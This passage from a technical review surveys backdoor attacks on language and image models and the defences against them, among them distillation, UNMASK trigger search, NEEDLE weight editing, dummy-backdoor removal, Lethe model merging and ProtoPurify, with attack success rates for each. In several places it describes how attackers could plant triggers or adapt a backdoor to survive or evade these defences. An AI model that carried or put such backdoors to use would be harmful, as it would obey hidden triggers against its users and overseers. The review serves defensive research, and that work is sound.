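The defender can also clean the teacher before distillation. Neural Attention Distillation lowered the ASR of one *BackWeak* teacher from 99.97% to 5.76%, but it also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87.97% to 70.67%. The student distilled from this cleaned teacher had an ASR of 3.34% and an accuracy of 85.73%, which is about four points less accurate than without the cleaning. The student recovered most of the accuracy the teacher had lost, presumably because its own loss included the correct labels.

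### Triggers that clean images already contain

An attacker can even use a trigger that appears in full in clean data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this a support-persistent backdoor in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, and they tested it only on images. The trigger is a feature that a few per cent of ordinary photographs share, such as a similar patch in one corner or a similar overall pattern of light and dark. The teacher learns to give all of these photographs the attacker's label. The attacker can later use the backdoor by copying the feature into another picture.

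A defender who distils on clean photographs therefore shows the teacher thousands of triggered inputs without knowing it. On ImageNet, four ordinary triggers had an ASR of 96% to 100% in the teachers and below 1% in the students. The two versions of the new trigger kept an ASR of 94.83% to 98.96% in the students. *INK* (2023) describes an earlier image attack with a similar idea and also reports that the backdoor was about as strong in the student as in the teacher.

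The backdoor lowers the teacher's accuracy, because the teacher has to mislabel clean photographs that contain the feature. Accuracy fell from 76.74% to 73.12% with the corner patch and to 74.62% with the light pattern. A defender who compared the teacher with a published model of the same design might notice the difference, but could easily blame it on ordinary variation in training.

Changing the transfer set helped in only one case. The backdoor survived distillation on photographs from another collection and even on synthetic images, where the student's accuracy was only about 15%. When Lee and colleagues left out every image of the attacker's target class, ASR fell to 0%. They attribute this to the loss of images with the relevant feature. A simpler explanation may be that the student learns not to predict a class it never sees. Either way, a defender doesn't know the target class and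 usually needs the student to recognise every class.

Reducing the teacher's influence also worked less well than it did against *BackWeak*. When Lee and colleagues lowered the teacher's share of the loss from 0.7 to 0.5, the corner patch's ASR fell from 94.83% to 52.51%, but the light pattern's fell only from 98.96% to 94.82%. After a poisoned teacher was fine-tuned on 1% of the data, the light pattern's ASR stayed at 99.8% in one network and dropped to 3.0% in another, whose accuracy fell by about 13 points.

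A trustworthy teacher doesn't protect the student from backdoors if the attacker can tamper with the transfer set. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) added altered images to the transfer set, each with a white square in the corner, that a clean teacher misclassified as the attacker's target. The student learned to link the square to the target, although the teacher never responded to the square. The closest result for language models comes from Sumit and colleagues, who found that some students learn a backdoor from 150 poisoned examples without a poisoned teacher.

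### Learning from probabilities or from text

De Muri and colleagues trained all their students on the teacher's full probabilities, which may transfer a backdoor that would rarely show up in sampled text. Suppose the teacher has a 0.2% probability of starting its answer in French whenever a prompt contains one trigger word. Sampling answers to 10,000 such prompts would produce about 20 in French. De Muri and colleagues sampled their teachers' text at a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely words rarer still and would leave one or two. A student trained on that text would get almost no examples of the backdoor, while a student trained to match the probabilities would get a slight push towards French on all 10,000 prompts.

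Mansurov and colleagues' refusal backdoors show the difference in language models. Their common-word trigger consisted of "name", "difference" and "many". For students trained on Dolly prompts, the table gives the percentage of prompts refused with this trigger, then the percentage refused without it.

| Student | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 / 1.0 | 69.0 / 5.0 |
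| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5 / 1.5 | 85.5 / 4.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0 / 1.0 | 56.5 / 6.0 |

The difference is large for every student, though most of these figures come from a single training run. Many of the refusals were replies that the question was unclear. Three stray words can cause such replies by making a prompt ungrammatical, so the lack of control strings matters here too.

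Training on text is clearly safer on this evidence, which covers only refusals and small transfer sets. Nobody appears to have tested whether a jailbreaking or French backdoor with a common-word trigger transfers through text alone. A much larger set of prompts would produce more of the rare answers that reveal the backdoor, and Dubiński and colleagues' student models eventually learned a French backdoor from the text of millions of number sequences.

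Large public datasets can also contain the full trigger by chance, as 128 of Alpaca's prompts do. If the French teacher responded to these prompts in French as often as it did to triggered prompts in testing, it would give about 118 French answers. That is between the 60 triggered prompts that had little effect on Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students and the 150 that gave them a strong backdoor. A simple language check would find and remove the French answers, but it wouldn't help against a jailbreaking backdoor, because the teacher's answers to harmless prompts look the same with or without the trigger.

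## Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known trigger

BeDKD starts by reversing the labels of clean examples, which works for labels such as Positive and Negative but not for free text such as a paragraph of advice. A defender of a text-generating model doesn't need labels if they have a trigger that works. They can ask the model the same question with and without the trigger, and the answer without it shows how the model should behave. The trigger can be the attacker's, if the defender finds it, or one that the defender plants in the hope that removing the planted backdoor will also remove the attacker's.

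### Searching a prompt for the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes UNMASK, a defence for masked diffusion models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many steps, often several at a time, rather than writing from left to right. They can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt. UNMASK uses this ability to score each token of an incoming prompt on two properties that a trigger should have.

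One measure is how much the token influences the answer. UNMASK blanks out the token and uses the KL divergence at each position in the answer to measure how much the model's first-step predictions change. It averages the five largest values because a trigger may control only part of the answer.

The other is independence from the rest of the prompt. Let c be the probability that the model gives the token when it can see the other tokens, and m the probability when the whole prompt is blank. Then

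independence = m / (m + c)

In a made-up example, the model might give "France" in "What is the capital of France?" a probability of 0.05 with the context and 0.0001 without it, so its independence is 0.002. A stray "sudo" might have a probability of 0.000002 with the context and 0.00001 without it, so its independence is 0.83. UNMASK multiplies influence by independence, so "France" gets a low score even though the answer depends on it.

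If the highest token score in a prompt exceeds a threshold, UNMASK flags the prompt and treats the highest-scoring token as the suspected trigger. The defender uses about 50 clean prompts to set the threshold so that UNMASK flags roughly 5% of them. The check takes less than a second per prompt.

The tests of UNMASK covered 40 poisoned models. In eight, the trigger was "sudo" at the start of the prompt, and in the other 32 it was a rare token, such as "kerfuffle", at a random position. At a false alarm rate of 5%, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older defences adapted to these models. It also identified the right token more than 99% of the time. Influence alone did no better than chance against one backdoor, and independence alone caught only 66% of triggered prompts in one group of models, where the combined score caught 99%.

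### Distilling the trigger away

Once the defender has the trigger, the poisoned model can teach a copy of itself. The defender freezes the original as the teacher and adds LoRA weights to the copy, which becomes the student. Let x be a clean prompt and x⁺ the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Training minimises

L = Σⱼ KL(p(x) ‖ q(x⁺)) + β · Σⱼ KL(p(x) ‖ q(x))

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's first-step predictions at position j of the answer, and β is 1. The first term trains the student to answer the triggered prompt as the teacher answers the clean one. The second keeps the student's answers to clean prompts as they were.

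Only the second term of this loss starts at zero, whereas in plain self-distillation the whole loss does. The first term starts high because the student's input contains the trigger and the teacher's doesn't. Unlike BeDKD's punish loss, the first term also gives the student a definite target and stops falling when the student reaches it.

This method needs no labels and no clean model, as long as the poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger. The tested models mostly did. Without the trigger, all but one gave the attacker's output on at most 4% of prompts, and the other complied with 18% of harmful requests.

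With 512 unlabelled Alpaca prompts, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%. The highest remaining rates were 5% and 4%, for two backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. Another language model rated the quality of the answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average rating fell only from 3.57 to 3.56. One model's rating fell noticeably, from 3.76 to 3.38.

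An ordinary left-to-right model could train on much the same loss. The search is harder to adapt, because such a model can't directly fill in a blank using the words that come after it.

### Triggers the search could miss

UNMASK can only find a trigger that someone uses. A defender who has just downloaded a model has no triggered prompts to search. On a busy service, most flagged prompts will be false alarms if triggered ones are rare, and each false alarm points to a harmless word. It would be sensible to check a suspected trigger before training on it, by inserting it into other clean prompts and seeing whether the same strange output appears.

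The researchers ran several adaptive tests, but these measured only detection, not removal. Triggers of two or three words were usually easy to detect, though UNMASK detected "beautiful butterfly gone" only 61% of the time in one model. Common words didn't help the attacker evade detection. "Given" appears in 23% of the clean coding requests used for training, and UNMASK still detected every prompt that used it as the trigger.

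Backdoors with longer triggers could be harder to remove. UNMASK reports a single token, but a composite backdoor like the one Huang, Zhao and colleagues built responds only when all parts of its trigger are present. If the defender inserts only one part, the poisoned model already answers normally, so the first term of the loss is close to zero and the student unlearns almost nothing.

UNMASK measures the difference between the model's first-step predictions with and without the trigger. In the most direct test, the attacker tried to hide the backdoor by penalising this difference. Even the smallest penalty in the reported comparison cut the backdoor's ASR from 82% to 6%.

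That is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor in one model, and the appendix gives a toy example of how an attacker might evade UNMASK. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each equally likely to be A or B. The tokens usually match with the trigger and usually differ without it. Each token on its own is 50% likely to be A either way, so the first-step predictions are identical and UNMASK detects no influence. Distillation on first-step predictions wouldn't remove such a backdoor either. It is unknown whether a real model can learn a useful backdoor of this kind.

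Triggers based on style or syntax are a problem for UNMASK because it scores one token at a time, and in a request written in the manner of Shakespeare, no single token carries the trigger. The experiments didn't include triggers of this kind.

### What knowing the trigger is worth

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) assume that the defender already knows the trigger and how to insert it. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly instead of training the model. They compared it with fine-tuning on clean examples, and with fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger added to each prompt. The table gives the average ASR (%) over six backdoors.

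| Method | Uses the trigger | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.50 | 99.08 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25 | 65.42 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added | Yes | 29.42 | 29.58 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67 | 5.00 |

The 29% averages combine very different results. Fine-tuning with the trigger added left ASR at 1% or less for backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse harmless requests, but between 84% and 91.5% for backdoors that made it insert a secret key into computer code.

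Kim and colleagues trained the code backdoors to respond only when the prompt also asked for code. The fine-tuning examples came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so most presumably never activated the backdoor. A defender who knows the trigger evidently also needs to know which requests it works on. NEEDLE had coding prompts for these backdoors, which may partly explain its lead.

NEEDLE runs the model on triggered and ordinary prompts and averages each layer's activations separately for the two sets. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, b, associated with the backdoor. NEEDLE then changes the weights so that the edited layers no longer write anything along b.

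The difficulty is that b overlaps with the directions a model uses when it refuses harmful requests. In one Gemma model, removing b alone raised the share of harmful responses by 14 points. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and edits each output matrix W to

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

Here u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. In a two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is (1, 0), b is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer writes (3, 1). So u is (0, 0.8), and the amount written along b is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The edit changes the output to (3, 1 − 0.8 × 2.6/0.64), or (3, −2.25). The refusal part is still 3, and the amount along b is now 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0.

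NEEDLE makes a further correction after editing each layer, because changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones. In the Gemma model above, the full method limited the rise in harmful responses to about 6 points. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1% in both model families.

The closer b is to the refusal directions, the smaller u is and the larger the edit must be. If b lay entirely in their span, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible. This fits NEEDLE's results, which were weakest for backdoors whose output is itself a refusal. In Qwen, the ASR for these backdoors was still 11.5% and 15.5% after the edit. Kim and colleagues didn't test backdoors designed to evade this kind of edit.

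### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger can use a trigger of their own, in what Iwahana and colleagues call a dummy backdoor. The procedure has two stages for a downloaded model that may comply with harmful requests when an unknown trigger is present.

1. Train the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic". Include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't lose its general caution.
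2. Train the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

Neither stage uses the attacker's trigger. The table shows the ASR (%) for that trigger in the model as received and after both stages.

| Attacker's trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 → 1.01 | 84.85 → 1.01 | 77.78 → 0.00 |
| Shakespeare style | 92.93 → 7.07 | 87.88 → 3.03 | 86.87 → 1.01 |
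| Question pattern | 77.78 → 2.02 | 74.75 → 1.01 | 54.55 → 0.00 |

The whole procedure took under nine minutes on one graphics card. In a variant, defenders train the model themselves and mix the dummy examples into the suspect data. This variant also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It removed three unknown backdoors at once, leaving none above about 4%.

Simply teaching the model to refuse harmful requests was much less effective. In Llama, it left ASR at 57.58% for the random string, 87.88% for the Shakespeare style and 24.24% for the question pattern. The trigger in the second stage therefore seems to matter, but it is less clear that the first stage matters.

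When Iwahana and colleagues used the style of the Bible as the dummy trigger, the models complied with 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style even before the dummy backdoor was planted. Planting it changed little, yet removing it cut the ASR of every unknown trigger to about 2% or less. Some of the benefit may come from training the models to refuse disguised harmful requests. Running the removal stage without first planting the dummy backdoor would show how much.

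The Mistral models also scored about half a point lower after the repair on MT-Bench, a 0-to-10 test of general helpfulness. The Llama and Qwen models mostly improved slightly.

### Do backdoors with the same aim share a mechanism?

Iwahana and colleagues explain the result by how triggers change the model's activations. For each layer, they take the activations for a harmful request with the trigger, subtract those for the same request without it, and average the differences over 50 requests. They then compare the average changes for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

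In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two styles, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, while triggers of different types usually had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Similarity varied much more in early layers, which makes sense if the model first has to recognise different signals and only later switches from refusing to complying.

The similarity could simply reflect similar answers, since both triggers lead to compliance. To check this, the researchers searched for a string of text that makes a model comply without changing its weights. On 16 requests where both triggers and the searched string produced similar answers, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the effect of the string. Similarity also stayed high on requests where the backdoors gave dissimilar answers, although there were only four of these.

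These checks make it unlikely that similar answers explain the whole effect, but joint training still could. The models in this analysis learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have led them to use the same internal mechanisms for both. A downloaded model, by contrast, learns the attacker's backdoor first and the dummy one later.

As the explanation predicts, a dummy backdoor with a different aim works badly. In models with an unknown backdoor for harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model begin its answer with "You are stupid", then removed it. The unknown backdoor's ASR fell from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen, but rose slightly in Mistral, from 82.83% to 83.84%.

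### Removing one backdoor out of eight

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests more broadly whether the aim is what matters. Each model had eight backdoors, in four pairs. One pair switched the text to French or German, another made it positive or negative, and a third put it in capitals or lower case. The last pair produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

Each removal took 20 training steps on about 20,500 sequences of ordinary web text, roughly 200 of which contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control model trained without triggers kept all its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain why models in the other runs lost theirs.

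Removing one backdoor often suppressed others with different aims. In the same Llama model, removing either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the switch to French, and removing the French backdoor suppressed the case changes. But removing one of the two backdoors that produce fixed sentences did not reliably remove the other, even though their aims are almost the same.

A shared aim is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for removal to carry over. Iwahana and colleagues reduced an unknown "You are stupid" backdoor in Mistral to 3% or less, but the dummy produced exactly the same words, so a defender who knows only that the attacker's backdoor inserts some fixed sentence may do much worse.

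*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests that whether removing one backdoor also removes another depends on how similarly the two removals change the model. The paper measures how far each removal moves the activations of every attention head and other main block on a triggered input, then adds up the absolute differences between the two removals. If one removal moves three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and another moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance between them is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3.

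When removing one backdoor produced changes close to those needed to remove another, the second usually disappeared too. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. ASR often stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

Part of this correlation probably arises because each run contributes many points and both quantities tend to fall during training. The measure also compares how far each component moved but ignores the direction. The larger drawback is that defenders can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor, because they would need the attacker's trigger and a completed removal to compare with.

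The experiment comes closest to a real defence with the GAPERON models, whose developers planted French and German triggers during pretraining. The researchers added the other six backdoors later. Removing one of these six, which switched text to lower case, also weakened the two language triggers, so a backdoor planted late can help remove one planted much earlier.

The models may partly have learned to ignore strings of rare words in general. A further test replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Removal had not carried over strongly between these two backdoors even with the original trigger, so the test provides little evidence about whether the trigger's form matters.

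### Methods that claim to work for any aim

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant two backdoors that output a neutral phrase, "What can I say", and do not try to match the attacker's aim. They add a loss that pulls the final-layer features of the two planted triggers together, and find that inputs with the attacker's trigger tend to join the same cluster. The model then gives the neutral phrase for all three triggers. Finally, they train the model on the planted triggers paired with correct answers.

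Lin and colleagues report that the defence reduced the average ASR from over 94% to 4.41%. The latter figure equals the average for film reviews across three models. In the case they describe in detail, the attacker's backdoor added "Aha" to the start of the answer. The attacker's backdoor and the known one both insert a short, irrelevant phrase, so their aims are more alike than they first appear. Overwriting one phrase with another may also be easier than restoring a model's willingness to refuse.

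Rachapudi and colleagues got weaker results when they ran this method against triggers that produced hate speech and misinformation. The attack success rate was still 13.28% in Mistral, 27.12% in Llama and 22.88% in Qwen. They were proposing a competing defence, BackFlush, which plants no backdoor.

BackFlush first trains the suspect model on ordinary science questions, together with clean trivia questions. It then makes the model unlearn the science questions while it continues to train on the trivia. Gradient ascent did this effectively, but it also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who owns it. The preferred version takes the model's average final-layer features for a science question, h₀, and trains the current features h to point the opposite way:

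L = 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

The loss starts at 2, when h still equals h₀, and reaches 0 when h points the opposite way. Because it can't fall below 0, it avoids the runaway training that gradient ascent can cause. ASR fell from over 93% to below 1% in all three models, and the watermark survived.

BackFlush needs a clean model only for detection, which comes before removal. It trains a new backdoor into both the suspect model and the clean one, and treats a lower initial loss in the suspect model as a sign of poisoning. A defender without a clean model could skip detection and go straight to removal, but would risk altering a model that was not poisoned.

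Two omissions are better reasons to be cautious about the removal results. Both stages include training on clean trivia, but Rachapudi and colleagues don't report what that training achieves without the science questions. They also don't report how well the repaired model answers science questions, where one would expect the damage.

Some of the numbers are also doubtful. In the test of different trigger types, the starting ASR and clean accuracy for typos, repeated words and phrases match Lin and colleagues' averages for Mistral, Llama and Qwen to two decimal places. Six such matches between different experiments can hardly be chance, so the test's starting values are unreliable. Until someone repeats the work, BackFlush is weak evidence that a defender can ignore the attacker's aim.

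Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different aims and removing them together, which would take more work and might make the model less useful. This defense would still depend on guessing roughly what the attacker wants, and a model that writes text can misbehave in an unlimited number of ways.

None of these experiments with planted backdoors or auxiliary data included an adaptive attack. An attacker can't know which dummy trigger a defender will choose, but they could train a backdoor whose internal changes differ from those of the obvious dummies. They might not need to, since the two fixed-sentence triggers already survived the removal of most other backdoors, even though nothing had been done to protect them.

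## Merging and editing weights

NEEDLE removes a backdoor by editing weights directly, but the defender has to know the trigger. Without the trigger, a defender needs another way to tell which weight changes produce the backdoor and which produce ordinary skill. Lethe and ProtoPurify use the clean model that the attacker started from, and Lethe also uses clean data from the task. Li and Kim's method needs some clean text but no clean model.

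### Averaging the poisoned model with a clean one

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a user who pays an outside company to fine-tune the user's pretrained model on the user's data. The model the company returns may have a backdoor. The user still has the original model and data, both presumably clean, but lacks the resources to repeat all of the fine-tuning.

In Lethe, the user fine-tunes the pretrained model with LoRA on about 10% of the data. This gives a clean model with the same architecture as the poisoned one, so the user can combine the two weight by weight. The simplest way is a weighted average:

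θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_poisoned

where t is the clean model's share. The table shows a made-up example with t = 0.5 and two weights, one used for the task and one for the backdoor.

| Weight | Pretrained | Clean model | Poisoned model | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Backdoor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Averaging the weights keeps in full what both models learned about the task but halves the backdoor, which only the poisoned model learned. The halved backdoor may have no visible effect, because a classifier picks the label with the highest score. Suppose the text gives the correct label a lead of 4 points and the trigger adds 6 to the attacker's label, so the attacker's label wins by 2. At half strength, the trigger adds 3, and the correct label wins by 1.

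Unlike fine-mixing, Lethe fine-tunes the clean model on the task before merging it with the poisoned model, so the merged model keeps more of the poisoned model's ability on the task.

By default, Lethe merges models by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc instead of a straight line. The two models' shares are sin(tφ)/sin φ and sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ, where φ is the angle between their weight vectors. The difference from linear merging is tiny when the angle is small, as it usually is for two models fine-tuned from the same base. At 10 degrees and t = 0.5, each share is 0.502 instead of 0.5. Both methods scored 91.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy.

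### Adding definitions to the prompt

Lethe's other step changes the prompt. The TextRank algorithm links neighbouring words in the prompt into a network and picks out the words with the strongest links. Lethe looks these up in WordNet, a dictionary database, and adds their definitions to the prompt. This neutral, relevant text is meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested each step separately against the composite backdoor with the triggers "instantly" and "frankly". The task was to label the emotion in short messages from the Emotion dataset. The table gives ASR in per cent.

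| Model | No defence | Definitions only | Merging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9 | 61.9 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 98.2 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Merging accounts for nearly all of the effect. Definitions alone barely affect Llama 2, but they help noticeably once merging has weakened the backdoor, perhaps because the trigger's remaining influence is small enough for a mild distraction to override.

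The user has to add definitions to every prompt, and these definitions sometimes don't help. In the later USENIX Security version of *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues examined 20 cases where adding definitions failed. In seven, TextRank picked uninformative words such as "really". In five, WordNet supplied the wrong meaning, once defining "get" as a shot in sport. In the other eight, the definitions were fine but the backdoor still worked.

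### Results by attack

The next table gives ASR for Llama 2 7B. The first five attacks target the Emotion task and the last three a chat assistant. BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT plant a backdoor by editing a few weights. DTBA spreads its trigger over several conversation turns, AutoPoison trains the model on answers written to follow the attacker's instructions, and VPI makes the model follow a hidden instruction when a certain topic comes up.

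| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Attention Distillation | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 100 | 100 | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| BadEdit | 100 | 8.7 | 37.9 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 99.0 | 5.2 | 41.3 | 3.6 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 3.8 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Layer weight poisoning | 76.1 | 0.3 | 49.8 | 2.0 |
| DTBA | 38.0 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| AutoPoison | 31.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| VPI | 43.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

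Lethe beats distillation against every attack. Its lead over plain fine-tuning comes mostly from the composite backdoor and DTBA, since fine-tuning does about as well against the other attacks. Against the three editing attacks, fine-tuning leaves the model more accurate, at 92% to 94% compared with 82% to 84% for Lethe. But fine-tuning takes over 215 minutes on the Emotion task, compared with 32 to 34 for Lethe and about 175 for distillation.

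Models poisoned by editing classified only 71% to 76% of ordinary messages correctly, and merging raised this by 6 to 13 points. The improvement presumably came from the clean model, which may well be more accurate by itself. If so, the user could deploy the clean model and discard the poisoned one. Merging is more useful when the model the company returns is better than anything the user can train on a tenth of the data.

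If the original data is unavailable, generated data can replace it, though with worse results. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 five examples and had it write 1,600 more. With these, the attack success rate for the composite backdoor was 6.7%, compared with 3.1% using the original data, and accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 92.9%. Applying Lethe to models without a backdoor changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

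### An attacker who expects the merge

The company that plants the backdoor has the user's data and pretrained model, so it can train a clean model much like the user's. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who trains such a model and subtracts it from the poisoned one to try to cancel the merge. The table gives ASR for the composite backdoor on the Emotion task.

| Model | Ordinary attack, after Lethe | Adaptive attack, before Lethe | Adaptive attack, after Lethe |
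|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 3.6 | 96.4 | 13.1 |
| GPT-J | 8.9 | 87.1 | 9.9 |
| Llama 7B | 4.8 | 70.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.1 | 100 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 1.2 | 100 | 10.6 |

Chen and colleagues report that the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.70% to 8.59% on Llama 7B, but 99.70% is the starting rate for the ordinary attack. The adaptive attack started at 70.7%. Lethe also did better on Llama than on the other four models. Averaged over all five, ASR after Lethe was 11.5% for the adaptive attack and 4.3% for the ordinary one.

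Lethe still removes most of the backdoor, but this attacker was not very strong. In the two-weight example, the attacker subtracts the clean model's changes from the poisoned model, which lowers the task weight from 1.2 to 1.0 and leaves the trigger weight at 0.6. This makes the trigger stronger relative to the task, but averaging with the clean model still halves the trigger weight to 0.3 and brings the task weight to 1.1.

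A more direct attack would double the backdoor's weight changes, so that averaging with a clean model halves them back to the intended strength. The attacker could also repeatedly average the model with a clean one during training, and continue until the backdoor works in the averaged model. Ge and colleagues did the equivalent for distillation by training image backdoors against a stand-in student. Either attack might make the returned model behave oddly before merging, but we can't tell from the subtraction test.

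Chen and colleagues also tested Lethe's other step, adding definitions, against an attacker who works out which definitions Lethe will add and puts the trigger in them. ASR in Llama 2 was 13.5% after the defence. The definitions had contributed little, so this result reflects the strength of merging more than that of the definitions.

### A library of known backdoors

Lethe needs data from the user's own task. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement with ProtoPurify, designed for a service that repairs customers' models. The service doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's output or even the task. It needs the clean base model that the suspect model came from, and public datasets to practise on.

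1. Plant known kinds of backdoor in copies of the base model. For each poisoned copy, train a clean copy on the same data and subtract its weights. The difference, called a backdoor vector, should contain the backdoor and little of the task.
2. Average the backdoor vectors from each dataset to make a prototype.
3. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, and choose the prototype whose direction is most similar to the result.
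4. Repeat the comparison layer by layer, find where the similarity jumps, and leave the layers before that point alone.
5. In the remaining layers, shrink the parts of the suspect model's changes that overlap most with the prototype.

In its last step, ProtoPurify uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix of changes into components, ΔW = Σ λᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ, where λᵢ is the size of component i. It measures the overlap between each aᵢbᵢᵀ and the prototype by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the results and taking the absolute value. If the overlap is well above the average for the matrix, ProtoPurify replaces λᵢ with (1 − α)λᵢ.

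Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix of changes has 5 in the top left corner, 3 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Its two components have sizes 5 and 3. If the prototype has 0.1 in the top left and 2 in the bottom right, the overlaps are 0.1 and 2. With a cut-off of 1 and α = 0.9, ProtoPurify leaves the 5 unchanged and reduces the 3 to 0.3.

Subtracting the clean copies in the first step is essential. When Chen and colleagues skipped this subtraction, the prototype contained the task as well as the backdoor, and accuracy on Emotion after the repair was between 0% and 24.4%.

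ProtoPurify was tested on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with five classification datasets. Prototypes made from the dataset under test were always left out. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five datasets. BadNets is the ordinary attack with a fixed trigger.

| Attack | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, Neural Attention Distillation | Mistral, Lethe | Mistral, ProtoPurify | Llama 3, ProtoPurify |
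|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 93.6 | 42.0 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| BadEdit | 96.4 | 56.5 | 15.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| VPI | 98.6 | 73.6 | 41.3 | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| BadNets | 86.7 | 57.5 | 46.9 | 12.0 | 8.4 |

ProtoPurify does far better than distillation on Mistral, but less well than its abstract suggests. The abstract gives an ASR below 10%, which only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack reached. The highest was 33.1%. It also gives a loss of clean accuracy below 3%, but accuracy on Emotion after the VPI attack on Llama 3 fell from 94.9% to 86.1%. (An ablation gives 46.1% for the same test, which may be a typing error.)

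The same library worked on chat models, even though it contained only backdoors in classifiers. ASR for DTBA, AutoPoison and VPI fell from 59.5–100% to 6.0–9.0%. Part of the effect may come from undoing fine-tuning, since shrinking any component moves the model back towards its clean base. Shrinking an equal number of randomly chosen components would show how much the prototype contributes.

Lethe also did much worse in these tests than in its own evaluation, although largely the same researchers ran both. In its own evaluation, Lethe reduced ASR for the composite backdoor in Llama 3 8B to 1.7% on Emotion, with 90.7% accuracy. In these tests, with the same model, attack and dataset, ASR was 10.5% and accuracy was 72.5%. Lethe's highest ASR on any dataset was 85.8%. ProtoPurify assumes the defender has no data from the task, so Lethe's clean model may have had less suitable training data this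 time. If so, Lethe depends heavily on having the right data.

### Amplifying the backdoor in advance

The adaptive attacker in the ProtoPurify tests estimates a prototype, finds the matching components in the poisoned model and scales them up before release. Scaling by a factor of 1.5 cut clean accuracy on Emotion to 48.3%, and a factor of 2 made the model incoherent, so Chen and colleagues used 1.2.

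When the service kept its prototype secret, the average attack success rate (ASR) after the repair was 8.6% on Emotion and 11.1% on SST-2, close to the averages of 9.7% and 9.8% for ordinary attacks. When the attacker had the exact prototype, ASR stayed below 10%, so knowing the prototype gave the attacker no advantage on SST-2.

With α = 0.9, ProtoPurify reduces a component of size 10 to 1. If the attacker first amplifies the component by a factor of 1.2, to 12, ProtoPurify reduces it to 1.2. With α = 1, ProtoPurify removes the component whatever its size. Amplification by 1.2 was therefore very unlikely to succeed, so its failure is weak evidence that ProtoPurify is robust.

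An attacker who has the prototype would do better to avoid it. While planting the backdoor, they could penalise overlap between the weight changes and the prototype, much as the attacker in the DUP tests penalised unusual features. They could also confine the backdoor to the early layers, which ProtoPurify does not edit. Layer weight poisoning already targets those layers, but it isn't among the six attacks in the evaluation. Whether a backdoor can avoid the prototype and still work well is an open question, and it matters most for a service that uses the same library for every customer.

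### Finding the weights that backdoors share

A defender may not have the clean base model either. Li and Kim work only from the suspect model, on the theory that different backdoors in it use many of the same weights.

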